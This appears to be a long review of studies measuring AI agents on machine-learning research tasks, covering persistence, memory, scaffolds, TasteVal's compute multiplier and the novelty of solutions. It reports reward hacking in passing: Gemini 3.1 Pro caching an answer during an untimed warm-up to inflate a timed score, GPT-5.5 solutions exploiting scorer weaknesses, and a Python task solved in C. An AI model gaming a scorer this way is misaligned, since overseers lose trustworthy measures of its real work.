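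Noise can mislead the agent as well. In a task on choosing training data, DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on a quick 50-prompt test with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An early result of 52%, against 48% for the original model, led it to spend at least six rounds trying to repeat a gain that didn't exist. When it switched to the full set of 541 prompts, it found that training had been making the model worse. Its best solution used eight examples, enough for one update, and only matched the original model. That still earned 0.93, because the task scored 38% as 0 and 48% as 1, and the original model was at 47.3%.

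The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 for the average of three runs but 0.122 for the best of three. Kimi K2.7 Code's average of 0.587 was well below Gemini's, but its best-of-three score of 0.729 was only 0.021 lower than Gemini's. Weaker models can often reach a good solution but do so less reliably. Some narrowing is inevitable because taking the best of several runs most helps the models whose scores vary most, as Xu and colleagues also found.

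### Persistence and the first attempt

Xu and colleagues tested 17 models on the same tasks and concluded that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. Models that took more steps and worked longer had higher average scores. On the task described above, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of measuring and editing over about 40 minutes. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 stopped improving at 50 to 80 milliseconds.

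This pattern doesn't show that persistence causes success. A more capable model has more promising ideas left to try, which gives it a reason to continue. The records Li and colleagues collected are also more mixed. On average, Gemini's first scored version reached 84% of its best score, and the model did little follow-up. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best score and made many improvements, but the two models finished almost level.

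Changing the scaffold gives somewhat better evidence. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the tasks in scaffolds other than the benchmark's usual one. One scaffold's prompt told the agent to keep optimizing and not submit its first working solution. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 with this scaffold and 0.21 with a lightweight one that lacked the prompt, but the higher-scoring setup cost about five times as much to run. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the scaffold that had the prompt than with the usual one, so more iteration doesn't help every model. Because the scaffolds also differed in other ways, the prompt may not account for the whole effect.

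Too much persistence can also be a problem. About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero, and Xu and colleagues read all 302 of them. Poor judgment about time led to two kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time without submitting anything. In nine of its twelve CUDA runs, DeepSeek took fewer than ten actions before the deadline because it spent so long reasoning about each one.

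Newer models can make use of a full day. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning research tasks. Average scores on hidden test data kept rising throughout. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours before Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. *EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, over 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours, with average progress following an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time.

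In AutoResearchExam's 24-hour runs, models that submitted more often did not score higher. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.26), but with only nine models it is hard to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the AutoLab result, because all the agents in these runs could work for the whole day, and some tested several variants privately before submitting one. Once every agent keeps working, the number of attempts may matter less than their quality.

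### Continuing a run without its memory

An agent that learns from its experiments should do better with its memory than without it. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting runs near their midpoint. The original agent continued normally, while a fresh copy took over the same program without the earlier conversation, the notes or the comments in the code. They compared scores only for the next version of the program each agent saved, because the fresh copy might relearn the lost lessons if it kept going.

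Over 32 tasks, memory raised the average scores of six of the seven models, by amounts ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code's average fell by 0.013, although memory helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. A few unfinished versions that scored zero pulled its average down.

The benefits took several forms:

- GPT-5.5 had already learned that a standard sorting method was slow and had moved on to a better one. Its fresh copy went back to the slow method.
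- LongCat-2.0 kept the settings it had found for training an image generator and got its best result at once. The copy searched again and chose worse settings.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro and its copy came up with the same plan for faster code, but only the original still had the details that made it fast.

These cases show that memory helps with tuning and execution as well as with choosing a direction.

Memory can also preserve a mistake. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and gave up. The agent with memory stuck to that conclusion, while a fresh copy without memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and did better. In another task, GLM-5.2 with memory kept refining its existing approach, while the copy without memory found a more aggressive variant that worked much better.

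Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on accumulated experience, while Opus 4.7 can form good plans with little help from it. Another possible explanation is that Opus had already reached a higher score by the midpoint, which left it less room to improve under either condition. The experiment measures only the immediate harm from forgetting, not how well an agent adapts its plan over the rest of the run.

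### Lessons carried to other tasks

The same study tested whether lessons from one task help with another. Each model reviewed its best run on a source task and wrote a short file on what had worked, what had failed and what it recommended. It then attempted other tasks of the same broad type with that file available. The test used four source tasks and 19 target tasks, with three runs per target.

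The lessons' effect on average scores ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 0.021 for LongCat-2.0. GPT-5.5 gained 0.063 and GLM-5.2 gained 0.040, while Opus 4.7 barely changed. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking the rules, verifying results and returning to the last good version when a change failed. Thirteen of its 57 runs had scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them, so much of its gain came from avoiding complete failures rather than finding better ideas.

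Some lessons were misleading. Opus 4.7 had learned that storing earlier answers could save time, and it spent six rounds trying this on a task in which inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to store the answer to an encryption-related calculation during an untimed warm-up and return it during the timed test. This raised its best score on that task by 0.620 without making the calculation faster. Its best-of-three score rose by an average of 0.003 across all 19 tasks, but if the false gain is counted as zero, the average becomes a loss of about 0.03.

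In a follow-up test of three models, written lessons raised average scores by 0.035, while access to all the files from the earlier run lowered them by 0.007. GLM-5.2 lost its gain when it used LongCat's lessons instead of its own.

Bespoke Labs tried a much shorter hint. They condensed insights from earlier runs into one sentence and gave it to agents on 22 tasks, with a limit of 200 turns. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.441 to 0.547, which is about 70% of the gain from its full-length runs, which scored 0.592. This suggests that Opus 5 could often carry out a good approach when told what to try. In early 2025, by contrast, agents on the speedrun recovered less than half of the human improvement even with pseudocode.

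### Getting past a plateau

Changing the scaffold can also make an agent reconsider its plan. Li and colleagues compared Claude Code with each company's own scaffold and the open-source OpenCode. Best-of-three scores changed by at most 0.035, but average scores sometimes rose by more, up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code. In this comparison, the choice among general-purpose scaffolds mainly affected how consistently a model performed.

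A scaffold built for research helped more on some tasks. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 examine runs by LongCat-2.0 on three software-speed tasks and revise the scaffold over four rounds. The revised scaffold included advice to find out what the scorer rewards, try a larger structural change when progress stalls, and protect the best version so far. It also prompted the agent after every five saved versions to assess whether it had reached a plateau.

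On one task, LongCat responded to this reminder by switching from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. It is debatable whether this was in the spirit of the task, which Xu and colleagues describe as a Python exercise using only the standard library. The average gain was 0.12 across the three tasks used to develop the scaffold, 0.06 on other software-speed tasks, and 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the scaffold for such tasks. There was no clear gain on other types of task.

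Zou and colleagues studied plateaus more systematically. They tested six agents on 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. The agents all ran on GPT-5.4 and differed only in the rule for choosing what to try next. Over 324 runs, the most elaborate tree search improved on the starting method by an average of 0.193 on the study's scale, and the greedy Autoresearch by 0.192.

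Step-by-step records of runs suggest that the best search rule depends on how common improvements are. A greedy search makes quick progress when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when most changes fail because it rejects any step that doesn't bring an immediate gain. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where improvements were common and sixth on tasks where they were rare.

Zou and colleagues used this finding to build AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily. If a set number of experiments in a row bring no improvement, it switches permanently to exploring several branches from its best earlier versions. Its average improvement of 0.208 was the highest of the seven agents, but only by a small margin, and the researchers designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks. Still, the result suggests that a simple rule written by people can supply some of the judgment about when to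 change course.

The study also tested whether twelve measures of each run correlated with its final improvement. Agents that needed fewer experiments to make their first improvement tended to finish higher (ρ = −0.29). Runs that moved further from the starting code also did slightly better (ρ = 0.12), as did those that concentrated on fewer directions (ρ = 0.14). Neither the number of distinct kinds of solution nor the amount of text the model produced correlated with the final result.

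These correlations are weak evidence about good strategy. They combine all 18 tasks, and on an easy task an agent is likely to improve both early and substantially. With twelve measures, one or two weak correlations could also appear by chance. Zou and colleagues found no benefit from variety, whereas on Kaggle, forcing an agent to propose similar ideas reduced its medal rate. But the Kaggle experiment changed how varied the ideas were, while Zou and colleagues only observed how varied the runs were.

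### Changing direction compared with people

None of these studies shows how often a good researcher would change course. Yan and colleagues provide a human reference by comparing 430 records of human work with runs by two agents in the same Kaggle competitions. Codex works on one version of the code at a time, while MLEvolve develops several branches. Both ran on GPT-5.4 mini for up to twelve hours.

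The researchers defined a pivot as an edit that changes the underlying model, data representation, training objective or validation method. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. Codex's figure is uncertain because some of its runs had only a few edits. Its rate was below 5% in each of its six longest runs.

Pivoting more often did not help by itself. Over the three edits after a pivot, people's scores improved more often than they fell, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes sticking too rigidly to a research direction and changing it too readily as common failures of agents.

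The agents also almost never returned to earlier approaches. Codex did so once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did in 344. The better human entrants went back in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and in 78% of those cases they ended up scoring higher than the earlier version. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also found that agents had trouble backtracking when an approach was failing.

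Codex still recovered its lost score after 89% of setbacks, compared with 79% for the better human entrants. But only 56% of its recoveries led to a new best score, whereas 96% of theirs did. Li and colleagues' recovery measure would not capture this difference, because returning to the previous level earns full credit.

Yan and colleagues then wrote a planning prompt based on what they had seen people do. They used it to instruct Codex to set up reliable validation early, combine different models, and check regularly whether it was stuck on one kind of work. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and changes in the other two were within the noise. Reminders at the same intervals without the planning advice did not help. The advice closed only part of the gap with people, since the agent's overall pattern of work still differed from theirs.

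This comparison favors people in some ways. They had weeks rather than twelve hours, they could read each other's public notebooks, and their records contain only the versions they chose to save. The results also may not apply to the strongest agents of 2026. On the speedrun, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 revisited old conclusions and found further gains, which the agents in this study hardly ever did.

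### How new the solutions are

An agent can adapt its plan well and still use only familiar methods. Li and colleagues took the best of three solutions for each model on each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. They checked by hand every solution Claude had labeled novel and agreed with that label for only three.

The largest group, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. The three novel solutions also used familiar parts, but in an unusual way. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, predicted the next frames of a video by estimating how objects were moving and then correcting the result. None of the three came from Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall.

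The rate is low, but the study doesn't report how many human solutions would count as novel by the same standard. The tasks reward any improvement, and known techniques are often enough to produce one. The researchers checked only the solutions that the model had classed as novel, so they could have missed novel solutions among the rest.

Another 16 solutions exploited weaknesses in the scoring. GPT-5.5 produced eight of them, out of its 36 best solutions, so some of its high scores reflect shortcuts rather than better programs. The framing measure has the same problem because it counts any quick route to a high score as a good direction.

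Models also differ in how much of their work is tuning. Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 rounds from each model's 24-hour runs. GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude models sometimes tested several settings privately before submitting, which hides some of their tuning. But the differences are large enough that the strongest models can no longer be described in general as mere tuners.

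## Choosing experiments when another agent writes the code

When o1 stopped improving on PaperBench after about an hour, the cause could have been poor planning or code that kept crashing. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, removes much of this uncertainty by giving every model and human expert the same coding agent. The models and experts only design experiments and interpret the results.

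Even with another agent writing the code, o1 did badly, so programming was not its only weakness. But Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models in the study, matched the experts with less than half as much computing. On these tasks, the early finding that agents are worse than people at strategy no longer holds for the strongest models.

The TasteVal result covers only part of strategy. *TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it measures only tactical taste.

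### How the work is divided

A participant, either a model or a person, describes one experiment at a time. The coder, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 GPU and returns a report, which the participant uses to decide what to do next. Participants can search the web, read the training data and watch training curves as they appear, but they can't write or read the experiment code.

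Several rules prevent the coder from contributing to the strategy. If a description leaves out something important, the coder has to report a failure instead of filling the gap. Its reports must not explain results or suggest what to try next. A monitoring model checks each description before the coder receives it and rejects any that dictate low-level code or are so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. The monitor made the same decision as Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 test descriptions. A second monitor checks the coder's reports for advice and for hidden test scores.

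Since an experiment can take hours, participants can also ask an assistant about the coder's progress. The experts asked a median of 28 questions per attempt. About a third of the model runs included no questions, and the median for the rest was four.

Each attempt has a budget of 40 GPU hours, but only time when the GPU is working counts. Participants can therefore think between experiments without using up the budget, within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time. No expert reached that limit, and only 1.3% of model runs did. Most models also could not end an attempt before the budget ran out, which rules out the early stopping that lowered scores on PaperBench and AutoLab.

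### A task about choosing training data

In an example task from the paper, the participant chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The coder then trains a small language model on the selection with a fixed program, although the participant can change settings such as the learning rate. The score is the model's average loss on new text in the nine languages, weighted equally.

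The main difficulty is that the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment would skip filtering and give each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, which would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The report gives a separate loss for each language, so the participant can see which ones are doing badly. The next experiment might repeat the Zulu text less often, or remove menus, cookie notices and spam from every language.

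None of these changes is hard to program, but it is hard to decide which are worth some of the 40 hours and to judge from one or two numbers whether a change helped.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's eight tasks to resemble research at leading AI companies. Before using a task, they reviewed its specification, examined trial runs by agents, and had a person try to cheat the scorer and then solve the task properly. They have kept the tasks private so that future models cannot learn them in training.

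### The experts

The human baseline comes from 24 experts and uses only the best attempt at each task, while a model's result combines its six runs. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours. The average attempt cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour and the cost of the GPU. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth as much.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected about 12% of the proposed experiments, compared with 2% for Opus 5.5. Incomplete descriptions caused three quarters of all rejections of experts' proposals. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten, as the experts learned. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, but more practice might still have improved the experts' results.

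### Measuring efficiency and final results

The compute multiplier measures how much GPU time a participant needs. In a direct comparison, it uses the highest score that both the model and the best expert reached:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach that score / model's GPU hours to reach it.

Suppose the best expert on a task reaches a score of 0.6 after 6 GPU hours and finishes with 1.0 after 36. A weak model reaches 0.6 after 30 hours and never improves on it. The highest score both reach is 0.6, so the model's multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, 6 / 30 = 0.2. A stronger model reaches 1.0 after 18 hours and goes on to 1.1. The highest score it shares with the expert is 1.0, so its multiplier is 36 / 18 = 2. The last 0.1 doesn't affect the multiplier because the expert never scored above 1.0.

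The performance multiplier compares results at the end of the 40 hours, not speed. A naive method scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. On the data-selection task, where a lower loss is better, the naive method might have a loss of 5.0, the best expert 4.6 and the model 4.5. The model's performance multiplier is then (5.0 − 4.5) / (5.0 − 4.6) = 1.25.

A direct comparison of GPU hours is not very informative for models far above or below the experts. If a model never reaches the expert's first score, the comparison can't show how far below the expert it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with one of three references: GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5. They then convert the result to the experts' scale, using other models that they can compare with two neighbouring references. If a new model is half as efficient as the Opus 5 reference on a task, and that reference is four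 times as efficient as the expert, the new model's multiplier is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Opus 5.5 came out after Opus 5, so its headline result depends on this conversion. The ratio between two references varies by up to ninefold across tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

### From o1 to Claude Opus 5.5

The table gives results for selected models, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the average number of experiments the participant proposed per run.

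| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
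| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 (0.18–0.61) | 33 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 23 |

The result for o1 helps to settle whether its weak performance came from its coding or its strategy, which PaperBench left open. Even with a strong coding agent from 2026, o1 needed about 14 times as much GPU time as the best experts to reach the same scores. It often failed to improve much on its first working solution and typically went on to try different settings for it. Poor coding by o1 can't explain this, because the agent wrote the code. The early studies were therefore right that models of that generation were poor at strategy.

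Newer models make better use of a long attempt. In the last quarter of the GPU budget, 43% of runs by Fable 5.1 still improved the test score of their chosen solution, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5.

The time limit also seems to matter less than it did in the early comparisons with experts. If the attempts had ended at any point from ten GPU hours onward, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier would have been between 2.0 and 2.4. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a longer budget would have put the experts ahead. On the four tasks for which they plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. METR's expenditure horizon therefore has no clear value within the range Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

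Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the experts' level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's compute multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. For the same reason, the average of 2.3 is a poor predictor of how Opus 5.5 would do on any one new problem. At the lower end of its interval, 1.15, Opus 5.5 would still be slightly ahead of the best expert attempts, but the evidence that models have improved overall is stronger than the evidence for any single model's score.

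Cheating doesn't explain the ranking. The study found no run in which Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra exploited the scoring. Across all the models, this happened in at most 10% of runs, and Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate partly to careful prompts and task design.

### Why efficiency rose faster than final scores

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change of pace.

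Both trends can be correct because progress slows as a run goes on. Suppose the best expert on a task reaches 0.8 after 10 GPU hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. One model takes 40 hours to reach 0.8. The expert needed 10 hours for the same score, so the model's compute multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. A newer model reaches 0.9 in 40 hours, so its multiplier is 20 / 40 = 0.5. The newer model's final score is only an eighth higher than the older model's, but its compute multiplier is twice as high.

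Something similar happened between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. The performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, a factor of 1.6, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, a factor of 8. The main change was that Opus 5.5 reached similar solutions sooner, though someone who saw only the compute multiplier might think its solutions were much better.

At the bottom of the scale, however, the performance multiplier can rise much more than the compute multiplier. From o1 to o3, the performance multiplier nearly doubled, but the compute multiplier barely changed. This may be because experts progress quickly at first, so a large difference between two low scores corresponds to very little of their GPU time.

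The same effect may explain part of the acceleration since December 2025. If models' final scores rise steadily into the range where each further gain takes much more compute, the compute multiplier will grow faster even without an abrupt change in the models. The conversion between references complicates this explanation because the newest models are not measured directly along the experts' curve. The performance data also can't rule out a real change of pace, because there are few models and the interval is wide.

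The faster doubling time seems fairly robust. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with various changes, including comparing every model directly with the experts, and the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled datasets still showed a break in the trend. The date of the break is less certain. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 was the best fit in only 48% of resamples, though in most of the others the best fit was a release close to that date.

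The choice of measure depends on the purpose. A laboratory with a fixed supply of GPUs would benefit from reaching the same result in half the time, because it could use the time saved for other experiments. Someone who needs the best model at the end of a project would care more about the final score, where the lead over the experts is 14%.

### How the experts worked

In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing important had changed. If two identical training runs can differ by 0.02 in loss, a 0.01 improvement in a single run is almost no evidence that a change helped. These experts later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than the variation they had measured. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

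The experts also usually tested one change per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each. This partly explains why experts ran about twice as many experiments in their best attempts within the same GPU budget. Batching runs can be efficient, but it delays feedback. An expert who sees a bad result after one run can drop the idea, while the model has already committed GPU time to the rest of the batch. In the best human attempts, experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 cancelled an average of 0.6, typically because of a bug rather than to abandon the idea.

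These observations come from reading a selection of attempts, so they are weaker evidence than the scores. They also seem to conflict with the August speedrun study, in which many agents measured noise carefully. The speedrun instructions may explain the difference, since they required an agent to train the model on eight seeds to claim a record. TasteVal has no such rule, and the strongest models seem less likely to measure noise when nobody asks them to.

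Fable 5.1 had a higher average compute multiplier than the best experts despite these habits. One reason could be that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little scoring noise, which makes repeating experiments carefully less valuable. When results are noisier, a model that doesn't repeat them could waste many GPU hours, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on AutoLab when it pursued an improvement that didn't exist.

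Models now seem fairly good at another kind of judgment, choosing which of their solutions to submit. The strongest models lost little by their choice, and their validation scores predicted their test scores well. Models in the middle of the ranking did substantially worse on both counts. The weakest models also lost little, perhaps because their solutions were so similar that the choice hardly mattered.

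### Combining known methods

None of the solutions in the study used a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

- A tuned solution follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- A composed solution combines published parts in a way that has not appeared before, but uses each part essentially as published.
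- A modified solution changes the structure of at least one of those parts.
- An invented solution contains at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

Fable 5 classed none of the 540 as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, and these experiments included failed ideas.

The human solutions, like the models', contained no inventions. Of the human solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The study therefore provides no evidence of a gap in inventiveness between models and people.

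However, 24 human attempts are too few to show that the two are equally inventive. If one expert solution in 20 were an invention on average, a sample of 24 would contain none about 29% of the time. The tasks may also give little reason to invent anything, since a participant with 40 GPU hours can usually gain more by combining methods that already work. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR counted a third of the later human records as inventions, but those contributors chose their own hours and had already tried most of the obvious ideas.

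The labels do show that better models have moved from adjusting one recipe to combining several, which takes more judgment about what is likely to work. Most solutions were tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, but most were composed in every group above that level, as they were for the experts. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol produced at most one modified solution in 30. But moving from tuning to composing is still fairly shallow progress, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it could slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

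### One agent in both roles

Separating the choice of experiments from the coding could put participants at a disadvantage, because a researcher who writes the code may notice a strange intermediate value or a faulty data file that never appears in a report. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, with the same budget and six runs on each of the eight tasks.

A single agent that both chose the experiments and wrote the code did about as well as the original arrangement with a separate coder. The compute multiplier was 0.80 for the single agent and 0.84 for the original arrangement. The ratio of the second to the first was 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the single agent used more reasoning effort for coding than the separate coder did.

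When the agent had direct control of the GPU, it completed about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Model fees fell from $190 to $101 a run because there were no other agents to pay for.

This check makes it less likely that TasteVal measures only an artificial skill, such as writing clear instructions. Opus 4.8 got much the same result when it designed experiments for a coder as when it did the research directly. The same would probably not be true of o1, because the coder is a far better programmer than o1.

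No expert took part in this check. Relying on reports may hurt experts' performance more than a model's, because experts normally inspect their own code. Their many questions to the assistant suggest that they wanted more information. If relying on reports did hurt them more, the original comparison understates what they could do. Every participant had the same Claude model as coder, and the study does not show whether other Claude models work better with it than non-Claude models do. GPT-6 Astra's high score suggests that any such advantage is not decisive.

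### Hiding the scorer and allowing more thought

In most of the experiments, participants could ask for a validation score that closely matched the final test. Real research often has no such score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that withheld the scoring program, the validation data and the definition of the metric. Participants knew that a hidden test existed but had to guess what it measured.

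| | Normal version | Scorer hidden | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

Hiding the scorer roughly halved the compute multiplier of both models, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The interval for the share of efficiency Opus 5 retained runs from 19% to 100%.

The experts worked only on the normal version, and they too would presumably have lost some efficiency without a scorer. The 0.54 is therefore a lower limit on how Opus 5 would compare with experts under the same conditions, and it doesn't show that people do better than Opus 5 without a scorer.

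Both models nearly always responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. On Kaggle, people had to supply a consistent evaluation. Opus 5 could do some of this work itself, but doing so still made it considerably less efficient.

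Opus 5's compute multiplier rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a scaffold that made the model keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens of text or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made Opus 5 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as at its usual maximum setting and cost 53% more. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped.

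With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment, and read more of the literature, as a careful researcher might. Like the weaker agents that were helped by reminders on AutoLab, the model seems to have been capable of better strategy than it used by default.

Predicting results accurately can also save GPU time. Models have closed about half the accuracy gap between a baseline that repeats a run's last score and the best prediction possible given the noise.

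### From eight tasks to AI research

TasteVal comes closest so far to directly comparing models and people at experimental strategy, but its conditions suit models in several ways. Each task has a clear goal and a score that normally takes less than ten minutes to compute. Everything runs on one GPU and participants submit one experiment at a time, whereas large AI companies run many experiments in parallel on far more hardware. Their researchers also have to coordinate with each other, which none of the tasks requires.

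Other conditions may understate what models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best scaffold, and the models spent about 3% as much money as the experts. A laboratory that gave an agent the same budget as an expert could run it many times and keep the best result.

Because the tasks are secret, other researchers can't rerun the experiments or check whether the eight tasks happen to suit current models. Results vary so much between tasks that a second set of eight, written by different people, could produce quite a different multiplier for Opus 5.5.

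The participants never choose the problem. Anthropic tests part of that skill separately by comparing models' preferences among research proposals with those of safety researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own proposals still fell well short of the ideas that human research communities later published.

The distinction greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of the recent improvement into a published model of AI progress, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes AI research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over to research at a much larger scale, and that skills TasteVal does not measure, including the choice of problems, improve just as fast. They call it a naive extrapolation. The third assumption is especially hard to defend using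 only tasks in which someone else has already chosen the problem.

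## Whole research projects without a supplied method

In TasteVal, every participant knew what to improve and could usually measure it within minutes. Whole research projects are more demanding because the agent has to come up with its own method and, in the most open cases, decide what evidence would answer the question.

Agents do much worse on these projects. On ResearchGym, an agent running on GPT-5 beat existing methods in one of 15 attempts, even though it could check its score as it worked. In a study from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly all the engineering for two open-ended projects without help, but researchers who had posed the questions rejected both of its papers. Of the recent results, this one best fits the early view that agents execute well but plan badly. But the study covers only two projects, and no human researchers worked on the same questions under the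 same limits.

### Beating published methods

Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that four major conferences had singled out in 2025. They used a language model to help narrow these to 90, then picked five by hand. To check that the tasks were sound, they restored each withheld method to its code and got close to the published results. They also blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers.

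The GPT-5 agent made three attempts at each task, each with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 in model fees. The 39 sub-tasks are mostly different datasets or settings, and each task has one main sub-task. The table gives scores on these main sub-tasks as a fraction of the published method's score. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the strongest supplied baseline's score on the same scale.

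| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
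| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

On four of the five tasks, the best of the agent's three attempts scored lower than the existing method it was supposed to improve on, even though the agent already had that method's code.

The large gap between best and average results comes partly from unfinished work. Three of the 15 runs produced no valid result on the main sub-task and counted as zero. In the materials-science task, only one run in three finished. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of all sub-tasks.

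The one successful run, on explaining time-series predictions, beat the baseline by an average of 11.5% across two versions of the same measure. The agent scored about 31% above the baseline on one version, where it also did well above the published method, and about 8% below the baseline on the other. The result is still impressive because the agent found a method quite different from the withheld one. In this run the agent worked more carefully than usual, keeping track of its results and changing its program in small, deliberate steps.

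Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

### Knowing the idea in advance

The agents' ideas were very similar. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new classes, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing what the model had already learned. On the materials-science task, the human researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them, while the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules. This narrowness is a failure of strategy, since the agents could search the literature and the prompt encouraged them to do so.

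But a better idea was not enough to fix the results. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the withheld method's main idea, without code or settings, its average score was 0.53 and it did not reach the baseline on any task. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but its program never generated any of the artificial experience the method depends on, and its score was 2% of the published score.

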